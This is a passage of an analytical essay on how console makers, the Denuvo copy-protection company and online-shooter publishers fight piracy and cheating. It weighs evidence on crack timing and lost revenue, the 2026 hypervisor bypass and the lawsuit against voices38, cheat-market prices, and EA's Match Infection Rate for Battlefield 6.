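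Pirates evidently don't always wait for hobbyists to break a console's protection first. Steil's own table lists the PlayStation 2 as hacked for piracy even though it had official Linux, which is awkward for his argument. His entry for the Xbox 360 leaves out a 2006 disc-drive modification meant mainly for playing copied games. A commenter defending the article accepted that this attack was about piracy, but said it was separate from the later work that made homebrew possible.

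The Xbox One offers another test, because Microsoft let hobbyists run their own software on ordinary consoles and continued to allow it. Tuttle (2016) announced the feature, Xbox Dev Mode, on 30 March 2016. A console in this mode can't run shop-bought games (Microsoft, *Xbox Developer Mode activation*), so installing homebrew this way doesn't produce a tool for copying them.

People used developer mode for much the same things as a hacked console. Input's *Microsoft almost killed one of Xbox's best features* describes owners paying a $20 fee and installing emulators, programs that run games made for other, usually older machines. Developer mode also made the 2024 break less useful, because the break gave users roughly the access they could already get.

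Developer mode can't explain the Xbox One's whole record, because the console had already lasted more than two years when Microsoft announced the mode. Better hardware is the obvious alternative explanation, and the effort Gaasedelen needed supports it. If the console had contained a mistake as basic as the original Xbox's useless check, a few curious people would probably have found it within 12 years, even if everyone else was content with developer mode.

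Demand for hacking the Xbox One may also have been lower, because many of its games were available on PC, where piracy was easier and hobbyists could already run whatever they liked. The PlayStation 4 went on sale in the same month and also had a PC-like AMD processor, but it gave hobbyists no official way to run their own software. Hackers had already got copied games running on it when Chen claimed in a 2019 abstract that it too had resisted piracy. That piracy fits Steil's theory, but the PlayStation 4 also had different security and more exclusive games.

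Some attackers don't fit any of these explanations. The fail0verflow group once dismissed the PlayStation 4 as uninteresting. Its *Console Hacking 2015* explains that the group changed its mind partly because hacking consoles is fun and partly because the machine turned out to be less like a PC than expected. The abstract for Gaasedelen's talk treats the word "unhackable" as a challenge. Developer mode offers little to someone who mainly wants to defeat the protection.

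So official access probably reduces the number of skilled attackers and delays a successful attack, particularly when a system has flaws that moderate effort would uncover. AI companies that give vetted researchers fewer restrictions may benefit similarly. But the two consoles don't show that pirates depend on hobbyists, and the Xbox One would probably have been hard to break even without official access.

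### Bounties, bans and forced updates

Console makers also pay people to report flaws privately. Nintendo started a public bug bounty program in 2016, and Microsoft and Sony followed in 2020. Sony offered at least $50,000 for a critical flaw in the PlayStation 4, while Microsoft offered up to $20,000 for flaws in its Xbox online service. Researchers usually agree to keep quiet until the company has released a fix.

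Publishing a flaw after it is fixed is safer than publishing it before, but it doesn't protect a console whose owner refuses the update, and that owner can learn from the publication what is wrong with the old version. Someone who wants homebrew or copied games can leave a console offline and wait for a researcher to publish. The 2024 Xbox break, for example, worked on three versions of the system software, and owners who had already installed a newer one couldn't use it.

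The maker can respond through its online service, by refusing to connect consoles that run old software and banning those that show signs of modification. Microsoft banned modified Xbox 360s, and pirates responded with altered disc-drive software meant to avoid detection. A ban leaves the modification in place but forces the owner to choose between copied games and online play, which is a serious penalty only for people who care about playing online with others.

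Updates work less well when the maker can't replace the flawed part. bushing and colleagues reported that Nintendo had sold 73 million Wii consoles by 2010, of which 30 million had vulnerable startup code. Nintendo issued nine updates in three years, yet the group's tool for launching homebrew reached a million users. That is only about 1.4% of consoles, assuming one console per user. The figure leaves out people who used other tools, including many pirates, but it suggests that a large majority of customers may never use a break, even a permanent one.

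Sony is now in a similar contest over the PlayStation 5. In September 2026 hackers released an easy-to-use "jailbreak", a break that lets a console run unapproved software. *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End* (Barr, 2026) reports that it worked on a wide range of system versions and let owners play games without paying. Sony released an update meant to block the jailbreak and required owners to install the update to use online features. Another update followed within days, and Barr thinks it was probably a further attempt to stop the hackers.

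AI tools may make such contests more frequent. In October, Mirchandani (2026) reported in *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* that someone had broken the protection on Nintendo's latest console with help from OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The break made homebrew and altered games possible, though with limitations. The Switch 2 had been on sale for about 16 months, so the break was not especially fast by historical standards. A single case also can't show how much of the work Codex did.

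Microsoft is again trying to give hobbyists something official to do. In October 2026 it announced Xbox Labs, a division for exploring new technology. Barr (2026), in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles*, sees it as an attempt to embrace people who use AI to modify games and move them to other devices, and thinks Xbox is more likely than its competitors to succeed. Barr advises Sony to find a way to mollify the people breaking into the PlayStation 5. A homebrew mode might have kept some of them from trying in 2020, but it would do less now because the pirates already have their tool.

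## Denuvo: copy protection that sells time

A publisher of Windows PC games has little of the control that helped Microsoft protect the Xbox One. It doesn't design the chips or write the operating system, and its customers can run whatever they like alongside the game. Even so, many publishers have paid since 2014 for Denuvo Anti-Tamper, from an Austrian company now owned by the security firm Irdeto. Crackers have beaten Denuvo repeatedly, but often only after weeks or months, and big games earn much of their money soon after release.

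### What Denuvo adds to a game

The first time someone runs a game with Denuvo, the program collects details about the PC and contacts a Denuvo server. The server sends back a licence, or "ticket", that works only on that machine, so a copy won't run on a friend's PC.

Older PC games often had a simple check for the original disc, which someone with moderate skill could bypass in an afternoon, according to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*. Denuvo is harder to remove because it mixes its checks into the game's own code and disguises them. A cracker who understands one mechanism still faces hundreds of other checks, along with false paths through the code, as Antipov explains in *Почему Denuvo так сложно взломать* ("Why Denuvo is so hard to crack").

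In a racing game, some checks might run only when the player reaches a particular track. A cracker could remove every check on the first two tracks, release the game, and then hear from users that it crashes on the third. The next Denuvo game has different code with the checks in different places, so the cracker has to do most of the work again. Few people have the skill, patience and free time for this, and they mostly work unpaid.

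Denuvo's protection inconveniences paying customers. It limits how many machines a buyer can activate, and a game that still needs a ticket could stop working if the company shuts down its servers. Many players also blame Denuvo for slowing games down, which the company denies. *Causa di Irdeto, DenuvOwO chiude i battenti* (Tagliaferri, 2026) reports a September 2026 comparison of the original version of *Assassin's Creed Mirage* with a cracked one. The cracked version's average frame rate was 15% higher and its minimum 76% higher. The comparison covered one game on one high-end PC, and the crack also removed another protection product, VMProtect, so it doesn't establish how much Denuvo alone slows games down.

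### How long it has held

The time that Denuvo keeps pirates out has risen and fallen several times. The table mostly follows the history in Tom's Hardware.

| Period | How long new games typically held | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About a month | Denuvo's first games came out |
| 2016 | Many months | Denuvo released a stronger version |
| 2017 | Days, later less than a day | Crackers learned to handle that version |
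| 2018 | Weeks or months | Denuvo added VMProtect to disguise more of the code |
| 2019 | Less time again | Crackers got past the new layer |
| 2020–2025 | Most stayed uncracked | Apparently only two crackers were working on it |
| Early 2026 | Hours | A bypass worked across many games |

Both sides have declared the contest over too early. In January 2016 the Chinese cracking group 3DM predicted that pirated games would disappear within two years, according to iGuRu.gr's *The Scene, δέκα χρόνια μετά* (2026). Later that year a hacker called Voksi bypassed Denuvo without removing it, and told Vice that 650,000 pirated copies had run this way in three days. Denuvo closed the loophole, but within hours the group CONSPIR4CY released a full crack of *Rise of the Tomb Raider*.

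In 2017 crackers broke *Mass Effect: Andromeda* in only ten days. An update then added a newer version of Denuvo to the game, and pirates could play only the older release, according to Techdirt's *Denuvo Strikes Back*. Two other games with the newer version had by then gone uncracked for nearly two months. But soon crackers were regularly breaking Denuvo games within a day, according to Schneier on Security's *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*.

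Few people were ever able to crack Denuvo. Techdirt's *Latest Denuvo Version Cracked Again By One Solo Hacker* (July 2018) credited the cracker Voksi with much, if not most, of the work against it, which he openly described as a personal grudge. Soon afterwards, Bulgarian police working with Denuvo identified Voksi and seized his computer. He announced that he was giving up piracy for good, according to TechPowerUp.

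Other people cracked Denuvo faster in 2019, even without Voksi. But during the long quiet period that followed, Tom's Hardware could find only two people still working on it, first Empress and then voices38. Both were slow, and the games they cracked had usually been on sale for a long time. Denuvo had improved by then, but the shortage of crackers probably explains some of its success. Similarly, the PlayStation 3 looked much more secure before skilled people had a reason to attack it.

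### What a few weeks are worth

If crackers eventually break a game, the publisher needs to know how much the delay was worth. The best evidence comes from *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, a paper in *Entertainment Computing* by William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina. He studied 86 games with Denuvo released between September 2014 and the end of 2022 on Steam, the largest online store for PC games.

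Comparing the sales of cracked and uncracked games could mislead, because crackers might prefer games that were going to sell well anyway. Volckmann checked whether features such as review scores predicted how quickly a game was cracked, and found little difference between games cracked quickly and the rest. He therefore treated the timing as close to random and used games that were still uncracked to estimate how the others would have sold without a crack. Publishers rarely release sales figures, so he estimated sales from the number of new Steam reviews and the number of people playing.

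His estimates fall quickly with time, as WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) sets out:

- A crack in the release week costs the game about 20% of its total revenue.
- A crack six weeks after release costs about 5%.
- A crack after twelve weeks costs almost nothing.

For a game that would have earned $100 million with its protection intact, keeping pirates out for the first six weeks would save about $15 million. Another six weeks would save most of the remaining $5 million in losses. After that, Volckmann sees little reason to keep Denuvo, especially since it can cause technical problems and players generally dislike it.

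Press reports disagree about the averages. According to the paper's abstract, Denuvo protects a mean of 15% and a median of 20% of total revenue. heise online's *Games* gives the same numbers, but as the loss during the first twelve weeks. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* gives an average loss of 19% when crackers break a game. Tom's Hardware reports that a cracked game loses about 20% of its revenue over the first twelve weeks, but doesn't mention how much the timing of the crack matters. The abstract is the better source, and it applies the 20% loss only to games cracked very early.

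The assumption that crack timing is close to random is reasonable but hard to confirm with 86 games. Crackers may care about things that review scores don't capture, such as how eagerly their friends are waiting for a game. The estimated loss would be too high if they hurry to crack games with heavy early hype, whose sales might have fallen quickly even without piracy, and too low if they choose games with lasting appeal. Fast cracks were also much more common in some years than others, so any change across those years in how PC games sold could distort the comparison unless the analysis allows for it.

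Complaints about Denuvo could also distort the sales estimates. According to *Studie*, a Rotterdam School of Management study suggested that players rate games with Denuvo worse than games without it. Some buyers may write reviews mainly to complain about Denuvo. If the publisher removes Denuvo after a crack, those reviews could stop, which would look like a fall in sales. Using player counts as well as reviews reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

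The loss from a crack after twelve weeks may be near zero because PC games earn very little after that point, as heise online explains. If a crack reduced all later sales by 20%, for example, a 5% loss at week six would mean that a quarter of the game's revenue was still to come, and a near-zero loss at week twelve would mean that almost none was. But some popular games sell for years at a discount. For them, the result makes sense only if late buyers are unlikely to pirate the game instead, or if the estimates miss some later sales.

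I would therefore trust the pattern more than the exact percentages. Early cracks seem to cost publishers real money, and the loss falls quickly the later the crack comes.

Publishers often behave as if they agree. Some removed Denuvo around the release date, as with *Doom Eternal*, and others later, as with *Resident Evil Village*. Removing it may also save them money, since Denuvo reportedly charges some publishers by the month or per activation.

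### One bypass for many games

In December 2025 a group called MKDev demonstrated a new kind of bypass on *Persona 5 Royal* and published an explanation. The bypass ran a hypervisor underneath Windows. Sony had used the same kind of supervising program to confine Linux on the PlayStation 3, but here the attackers supplied it. When Denuvo checked which machine it was on, the hypervisor intercepted the check and returned the values Denuvo expected.

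Denuvo's designers had put most of their effort into making the code hard to read and alter. The bypass falsified the information the code relied on, without changing the code itself. Because every protected game has to identify the machine it runs on, a method that worked on one game could work on others with much less additional effort.

Others quickly applied the method to new games, the best known being a group called DenuvOwO. Pirates had *Resident Evil Requiem* within about an hour of release and *Crimson Desert* on launch day. By late April 2026, they could reportedly play every protected single-player game. The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Now Been Bypassed on Every Non-VR PC Game* makes a similar claim about all games except virtual-reality ones, but its source is a list kept by the piracy community CrackWatch. That list could presumably include games whose bypasses ran badly on many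 PCs.

Some readers of GamingOnLinux (2026) objected to a headline saying that Denuvo was "fully cracked open", because the hypervisor method was only a workaround. They were right about the terminology. The difference matters to users, who need the hypervisor every time they play, but less to a publisher that was paying to keep pirates out during launch week.

The economics changed because attackers no longer had to break each game from scratch. Imagine publishers release 50 protected games a year and the only active cracker needs a month for each. At least 38 games will get through the year uncracked, even if none has especially strong protection. A bypass might take a year to develop, but once it exists, a few people can adapt it to all 50. Denuvo had relied on a shortage of skilled labour, and the bypass needed far less of that labour.

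Volckmann's estimates give a rough idea of what publishers stood to lose. If an unprotected game loses about 20% of its revenue to piracy, twelve weeks of protection saves nearly all of that, while a few hours saves almost nothing. But he studied a period when pirates could get only some new games. When they can get all of them, losses per game could be higher because more people may learn how to pirate, or lower because the same people may spread their limited playing time over more games. There is no good public estimate of how much revenue publishers lost in 2026.

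Voksi's 2016 bypass also worked on more than one game, but it depended on Denuvo's servers, so the company could close it for everyone within days. The hypervisor runs entirely on the pirate's PC, so Denuvo can't switch it off and can only change the protection in future games and updates.

### What pirates had to give up

The bypass was free but harder to use than an ordinary crack. Users had to turn off several Windows security features that stop untrusted software from running at the deepest levels of the computer. Early versions also required them to disable Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts Windows. The developers later removed that requirement, but the bypass could still make some PCs unstable, particularly those with older Intel processors, according to TechSpot.

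Users also had to trust the hypervisor, since it has complete control of the machine. Even if its makers are honest, a mistake could let someone else steal passwords or files, and the user might never notice. The makers provided a way to turn the security features back on after playing and urged people to use it, but Tom's Hardware doubted that many would.

Even some of the people who compress and redistribute pirated games were uneasy about this. They refused to carry the bypass until its developers dropped the Secure Boot requirement, and then labelled the releases clearly. Demand remained strong for traditional cracks, which require no such changes to Windows. So the class break was incomplete, and Denuvo may still have protected sales to people who would have downloaded a traditional crack but wouldn't risk their PC for a game.

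Voices38 met that demand with cracks that removed or disabled the checks in one game at a time. This work was also getting faster. At the end of 2025, voices38 described their cracking tools as maturing (Flores, 2025, *Video Game Pirate Says Their Toolset For Cracking Denuvo Games Is "Maturing"*). In September 2026, voices38 released five cracks at once after a 21-day break (Sobiraj, 2026, *Voices38 brachte fünf Denuvo-Cracks auf einen Streich*). Publishers therefore faced an almost immediate bypass and, for a growing number of games, a safer crack later.

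### Updates and online checks

Irdeto responded in the spring of 2026 by promising a stronger version of Denuvo that would not slow games down or need hypervisor-level access to the PC. Doing without that access limits what Denuvo can do, because it runs like an ordinary program and the bypass runs beneath Windows. Kirigiri, who releases bypasses, argued that Denuvo would therefore never be able to detect them properly.

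That may be too confident, since a program can sometimes detect odd behavior in the layer beneath it. TechSpot reported that DenuvOwO needed a few days instead of hours to bypass the protection on a collection of *Mega Man* games, apparently because Denuvo had strengthened it. A few days of protection at launch has some value, but it is far short of the twelve weeks after which a crack makes little difference.

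GamingOnLinux also reported on games from the publisher 2K that check in with a server periodically instead of only when the player first installs them. The repeated checks give the company more chances to notice and refuse a false ticket. They also inconvenience honest customers, who may find that a single-player game won't start on a long trip without internet access.

If the server only confirms that the licence is valid, a cracker can try to remove the check or fake the server's answer. A publisher could follow Ross Anderson's advice to keep critical code off the customer's machine, for instance by having the server decide the opponents' moves in a strategy game. But running part of a single-player game on a server costs money for as long as people play, and many customers would resent it.

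### Suing a cracker without a name

On 14 September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in California over cracks for 26 games, including *Hogwarts Legacy* and *Resident Evil Requiem*. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of them, so it sued under the DMCA's ban on circumvention, which lets anyone harmed by a circumvention bring a case. The film studios had used the same law against DeCSS. According to Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, this was apparently the first time Denuvo had sued a cracker in an American court. Makers of online games, however, have often sued cheat sellers.

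Denuvo's lawsuit asked for damages and an order barring voices38 from circumventing its protection in "any past, present, or future video game" (quoted in VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games*, 2026). The list of cracked games was already out of date when Denuvo filed it. Voices38 replied on Reddit that everything would "continue as normal".

DenuvOwO, which Denuvo had not sued, was the first to stop. It disbanded around 27 September after releasing bypasses for more than 60 games, as Sobiraj (2026) reported in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*. A member cited legal action as a concern, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026). A large piracy forum also removed links to the group's releases and banned some of its members.

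Denuvo still had to identify the person it was suing. It believed that a Discord account, a Reddit account and seven Steam profiles belonged to voices38. It first made 46 requests for data about these accounts, including payment histories. The judge objected to the likely invasion of privacy, so Denuvo cut the list to nine requests for names, contact details, IP addresses and similar information. The court approved these on 16 October (Frank, 2026, *Denuvo gegen Voices38*).

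The results were poor, as Van der Sar describes in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*:

- Discord returned a one-page record of a deleted user, with no email address, phone number or IP address.
- Reddit handed over nothing and raised eleven objections.
- Valve, which runs Steam, provided records for all seven profiles. The billing names differed, and the billing and login data pointed to several countries, including Germany, Brazil and Kazakhstan.

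Someone marked one of the Steam accounts as deleted on the day the court approved the requests. In November, Denuvo asked for another 90 days to identify voices38. It planned to pursue the email and internet providers behind the Steam accounts, and was also considering pursuing cryptocurrency addresses and a private file-sharing site.

Voices38 seemed to pause after the lawsuit. In early October, voices38 had released nothing new since the public reply, as Van der Sar noted in *Denuvo Asks Court to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Reveals Crypto Transactions*, though nobody knew whether the lawsuit was the reason. Later that month, voices38 released cracks for *Atomfall* and two *Demon Slayer* games. In November, voices38 announced a crack for *Phantom Blade Zero* from a new Reddit account with a zero in place of the "o".

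Other people were working on Denuvo too. In September the established group RUNE released the crack of *Assassin's Creed Mirage* that players used for the speed comparison. DenuvOwO had built its bypass from common open-source tools, and Tagliaferri reports a belief that others could reproduce it fairly easily. One forum user suggested that DenuvOwO's releases already contained the source code.

The lawsuit could still make piracy less convenient. If voices38 never appears in court, Denuvo may win by default, and a court order would make it easier to get accounts and download links removed. Fear of a similar lawsuit may also discourage people from taking over DenuvOwO's work. If nobody adapts the bypass to new versions of Denuvo, publishers could regain some of the delay they used to get, because traditional cracks still take work on each game. At least one major publisher evidently thinks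 Denuvo is still worth having. In September, Tagliaferri's outlet, Multiplayer.it, reported that the PC version of *Final Fantasy 7 Revelation* would use it.

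## Anti-cheat on the player's computer: higher prices and a published cheating rate

A game that uses Denuvo mostly needs protection for its first few weeks on sale, but an online shooter needs it for as long as people play. The shooter's publisher has more power over its customers, because it can require players to install the latest update and ban those it catches cheating. However, the cheater still owns the PC, and the PC needs opponents' positions to draw them on the screen. Much of the contest therefore takes place on the player's machine, between cheats that read the game's memory and anti-cheat programs that look for those cheats.

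### How anti-cheat moved deeper into the PC

Windows runs ordinary programs in "user mode", where one program can't freely read another's memory. The core of the operating system, or kernel, and its device drivers don't have this restriction. Early anti-cheat ran in user mode and relied mainly on making the game hard to study with a debugger. According to Collins and colleagues, companies began developing today's kernel-level systems in the mid-2000s.

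Cheat makers followed anti-cheat programs into the kernel. Windows normally loads only drivers with an approved signature, but some signed drivers from legitimate companies contain flaws, and cheat makers used those flaws to run their own code. Anti-cheat companies now keep lists of flawed drivers and block them. *Watching the Watchers*, a 2025 talk by Collins, Muench and Chothia at the Black Hat security conference, named four drivers that criminals had used in malware campaigns. Several anti-cheat programs block all four. The speakers concluded that cheat makers and anti-cheat companies move faster than malware authors and the companies that fight them.

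Most anti-cheat programs start when the game does, so a cheat that gets into the kernel earlier may be able to hide the evidence. Riot's Vanguard closes this gap by loading while Windows starts and running whether or not anyone is playing.

Some cheaters then moved outside Windows. They plug in a device that reads the PC's memory directly, so the cheat program doesn't have to run on the gaming PC. Anti-cheat programs scan for these devices, and their makers disguise the devices as ordinary parts such as network cards. Other cheats use virtualization, as the Denuvo bypass did. Some publishers have responded by requiring security features that make it harder to tamper with a PC before Windows loads. These include Secure Boot and version 2.0 of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can record what software the PC started with.

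The Black Hat talk also described a defense against class breaks. A cheat has to locate values such as a player's health in the game's memory. Each game update moves these values, so the cheat maker has to find them again. One system moves them continually by giving each player a slightly different version of the game and changing it at intervals. The cheat maker then has to build a cheat for every version or write a more elaborate one that searches for the values, and both take a lot of time.

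### What stronger anti-cheat does to the cheat market

Collins and colleagues, most of them at the University of Birmingham, tried to measure whether such defenses make a difference. They began with 80 websites that sell cheats, mostly hosted in Europe and North America. The sellers don't publish accounts, so the researchers estimated each site's revenue by multiplying its monthly visits by the share of visits that lead to a purchase at ordinary online shops, which they put at 0.7% to 4%, and then by the site's average price for a month's access. A site with 100,000 visits a month and an average price of $50 would have 700 to 4,000 buyers and take in $35,000 to $200,000 that month. They estimated that the 80 sites together have 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month and take in $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year.

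The wide range comes entirely from the uncertain share of visits that end in a purchase. Court records show that Veteran Cheats sold 5,848 cheats for *Destiny 2* in 19 months, whereas the researchers' method gave at most 3,699. This suggests that the true total could be near or above the top of the range, though the comparison covers only one seller and one game. The estimate also leaves out free cheats, private forums, and sites in China and Korea.

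In their later talk, Collins and colleagues said they had monitored the 80 sites for six months. They estimated that the sites had roughly 174,000 users at any time and that the top sites earned about $5 million a year. The user estimate equals the top of the earlier range, so it isn't independent confirmation. They also said that a cheat can earn its maker more than bug bounties do. If so, bounties like those console makers offer probably wouldn't persuade many successful cheat developers to report flaws instead of selling cheats.

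For the technical part of the study, the researchers tested the anti-cheat in 11 shooting games in late 2023. Their 14 tests covered the basic techniques used in cheats and the anti-cheat's response. For example, they checked whether it detected altered game files or code added to the running game, and whether it could ban a particular PC as well as an account. They ran the tests in each game's menu and again during play, then ranked the games by how much the anti-cheat stopped and how severely it punished the attempt.

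They compared the ranking with cheat prices on 21 sites and with the 37 days of status reports from nine sellers. In the table, "uptime" is the average share of time that sellers listed a cheat as usable.

| Game, from strongest anti-cheat to weakest | Where the anti-cheat ran | Uptime | Cheats monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Kernel, from system start | 50% | 17 |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 69.8% | 29 |
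| Battlefield 2042 | Kernel | 87.7% | 9 |
| Rainbow Six Siege | Kernel | 83.3% | 16 |
| The Finals | Kernel | 83.4% | 17 |
| Overwatch 2 | User mode | 73.8% | 10 |
| Apex Legends | Kernel | 77.2% | 25 |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 72.4% | 15 |
| Counter-Strike 2 (tied) | User mode | 86.2% | 11 |
| Team Fortress 2 (tied) | User mode | 100% | 1 |
| Battlefield 1 | Mostly on the server | 98% | 3 |

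Cheats for games with stronger anti-cheat cost more and worked less of the time. Anti-cheat strength had a correlation of 0.948 with the average price of a cheat and −0.765 with uptime. A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect linear relationship, positive or negative, and 0 means no linear relationship. The number of people playing a game had almost no correlation with the price of its cheats (−0.101).

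Downtime also raises a cheat's effective price. If a Valorant cheat costs $60 a month and works half the time, the buyer pays $120 for each month of use and may also lose an account.

However, eleven games is a small sample. The standard 95% confidence interval is about 0.81 to 0.99 for the price correlation but −0.31 to −0.94 for the uptime correlation, so the relationship with uptime could be anywhere from weak to very strong. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the games were independent, but several share an anti-cheat product.

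The uptime result also depends heavily on the games at the top and bottom of the table. Valorant and Fortnite have strong anti-cheat and low cheat uptime. The bottom three have weak anti-cheat and high cheat uptime, but the figures for two of them come from only four cheats in total. Among the six games in between, those with stronger anti-cheat generally had higher cheat uptime.

Cheats that were offline for long stretches pulled down the Warzone average, but at least eight of the 15 were up for the whole period. In every game except Rainbow Six Siege, at least one cheat worked throughout, so a buyer who chose well may not have noticed any interruption.

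The price result is firmer, but it doesn't prove that better anti-cheat raises prices, because publishers may spend the most on anti-cheat for games whose players would pay the most to cheat. The best evidence of cause comes from individual updates. When The Finals received a small update, half of its monitored cheats went down within a day. A few days later, another update included changes to the anti-cheat policy. Five cheats then went offline, but all five were back within a week.

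The study only partly supports the idea that anti-cheat must run in the kernel. Overwatch 2 had no kernel access but outranked two games that did, partly because it banned people for lesser offences and required a new phone number for each account. Warzone's anti-cheat ran in the kernel but detected none of the kernel-based tests.

The ranking also leaves out what publishers do on their own servers, such as analysing how someone plays. Battlefield 1 came last, but it relies mainly on such analysis. A seller can list a cheat as working while the publisher is gathering evidence against its users. Some publishers also delay bans so that cheaters can't tell how they were detected.

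### Suing the sellers

If courts could shut the sellers down, publishers would need less anti-cheat. Cheating in a game isn't a crime in most countries, though South Korea and China have laws against cheat software. Elsewhere, publishers have mainly sued for copyright infringement. Collins and colleagues reviewed the cases up to 2024 and found mixed results:

- **Nintendo** lost an early case over the Game Genie, a device for cheating in console games, because the cheats contained none of Nintendo's code.
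- **Blizzard** lost to the cheat seller Bossland in Germany and then sued it in the United States. Bossland didn't defend itself there, and the judge awarded Blizzard $8 million. Bossland later shut down.
- **Bungie**, the maker of *Destiny 2*, won $6.7 million from Lavi Cheats by arguing that the cheats were derivative works of its game. In an early ruling, a different judge rejected that argument against another seller, Aim Junkies. In 2023 Bungie also won against Veteran Cheats and Ring-1.

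All four sellers that Bungie sued were still in business in 2024, but only Ring-1 still offered a *Destiny 2* cheat. The lawsuits may have helped Bungie while doing little for other publishers, whose games the sellers continued to target.

Publishers can also pressure companies that sell more than cheats. Electronic Arts (EA) complained to Collective Minds, which makes the Cronus Zen and Strike Pack controller add-ons, about third-party tools for cheating in its games. Content and scripts for EA games then disappeared from the products' public sites and Discord server, according to EA's *Raising the Bar* (2026).

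### Battlefield 6 and the Match Infection Rate

Cheat prices are evidence of how hard it is to cheat, but they don't measure how often honest players meet a cheater. EA has published unusually detailed figures on this for Battlefield 6, a shooter it released on 10 October 2025 and protects with Javelin, its own kernel-level anti-cheat program.

EA's main measure of cheating is the Match Infection Rate, the percentage of matches harmed by at least one cheater. EA_Leeuw, one of the publisher's community managers, explained in a post about *Battlefield 6* that EA prefers this to counting bans because bans don't mean much if the cheaters have already spoiled people's matches. The rate fell from 6.9% to just over 2% during the game's public test before release, and averaged about 2% in the week after launch.

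To calculate the rate, EA counts a match as infected if it includes a confirmed or suspected cheater. According to EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026), a post on the January figures, EA can suspect a player based on player reports or social media videos, which it doesn't accept as proof on their own. EA also revises past figures as it learns more. It first put the rate for the end of December at 3.09%, then lowered it to 2.28% a month later.

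PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* raised the question of how EA can count cheaters it hasn't caught. EA's rate includes suspected cheaters, which partly answers this, but it misses those nobody suspects. The rate can also rise simply because EA gets better at detecting cheaters. EA gave this as one reason for the increase in January, when it became much better at detecting six "stealth" cheats designed to avoid attention.

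The table uses the figures from each month's report. Because of later revisions, one month's end often differs from the next month's start.

| Month | Start | Main turning points | End | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2.53% | Low of 2.03% | 3.09% | Original |
| January 2026 | 2.38% | Mostly rising | 3.60% | Original |
| February | 3.72% | 5.01% on the 15th, 2.30% on the 25th | About 2.5% | Original |
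| March | 2.53% | 3.27% on the 30th | 2.97% | Original |
| April | 2.39% | 4.95% on the 19th | 4.68% | Original |
| May | 4.81% | 5.61% on the 11th, 3.14% on the 19th | 5.09% | Original |
| June | 5.52% | 6.37% on the 11th, 5.88% on the 24th | 6.59% | Original |
| July | 4.62% | 5.74% on the 13th to 15th | 4.76% | Revised |
| August | 4.64% | 2.89% on the 25th | 3.24% | Revised |
| September | 3.51% | 3.27% on the 10th | 3.41% | Revised |

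EA said in its December post that it expected such ups and downs. It reported that the rate was just above 5% in mid-February, and that new detections and faster enforcement helped cut it to 2.30% within ten days. In March, EA began saving new detections for the next season, when it expected cheat developers to be more active. It released a few against specific cheats in April, but it reported that the rate climbed back to almost 5%.

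EA released its next large batch on 12 May, together with a ranked mode. The rate fell from 5.61% to 3.14% in about a week. According to EA, most cheat developers then switched to faking compliance with the TPM requirement. By the end of the month the rate had risen to 5.09%. Most of May's gains were gone in 12 days, whereas February's had taken nearly eight weeks to disappear.

EA reported that the rate had reached 6.59% by the end of June. But its analysts noticed a steady increase that didn't match anything they knew about cheating groups or tools. They traced it to reports against honest players, especially expert vehicle crews and helicopter pilots. One account had reported almost everyone it met. In August EA stopped counting players who had been reported over a long period but had set off no other warning and had repeatedly passed manual review.

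Kicevski (2026) reported in *Battlefield 6's July Anti-Cheat Rate Peaked at 5.74%* that the new definition cut the figure for the end of June from 6.59% to 4.62%, so about 30% of the apparent infections disappeared without any change in cheating. The drop from 6.59% in June to 3.41% in September therefore doesn't show that cheating nearly halved, because part of it came from the new definition. But under the new definition, the rate fell by about 40% from its July peak of 5.74% to the end of September.

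EA's strict enforcement of the TPM requirement can't have caused the fall to 2.89%. *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the rate reached this low on 25 August, three days before EA announced strict enforcement. The rate was slightly higher throughout September, when EA credited other new detections with helping to keep it stable, according to *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September* (Kicevski, 2026).

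Enforcement may still have prevented a rebound like the one in May, and the warnings before it may have deterred some cheaters. The end of the first ranked season could also have helped, since EA had found that competitive stakes make cheaters more active. The monthly figures can't separate these effects.

EA's other statistics did not reliably indicate the infection rate. In April, Javelin blocked 168,568 attempts to cheat, the lowest monthly total from December to September, but the infection rate roughly doubled. A low total could mean that few people are trying to cheat or the anti-cheat is missing them.

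EA also tracks the suppliers of cheats, and in each report between 91% and 97% of them had problems such as downtime or detection. The share was about 96% both soon after launch and in June, even though the infection rate was far higher in June. EA counts a supplier whose cheat fails briefly the same as one that gives up. By April, EA had dropped 116 of the 226 suppliers from its count because they seemed inactive, but cheating did not fall by half, presumably because many customers moved to the remaining suppliers.

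### From infected matches to cheating players

A Match Infection Rate of 2% can mean that far fewer than 2% of players cheat, because one cheater is enough to infect a match. Suppose every match has 64 players, and each has the same small chance *p* of being a cheater, independently of the others. The probability that all 64 are honest, making the match clean, is (1 − *p*)^64. If 98% of matches are clean, *p* is about 0.03%, or one player in 3,200. If 95% are clean, *p* is about 0.08%, or one in 1,250.

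When matches are smaller, the same share of matches with cheaters means a larger share of players are cheating. Valorant has ten players in a match, so if cheaters were in 1% of its ranked games, just above the rate Riot reported, about 0.1% of players would be cheating. That is three times the share in the first Battlefield example, even though the share of matches with cheaters is half as large.

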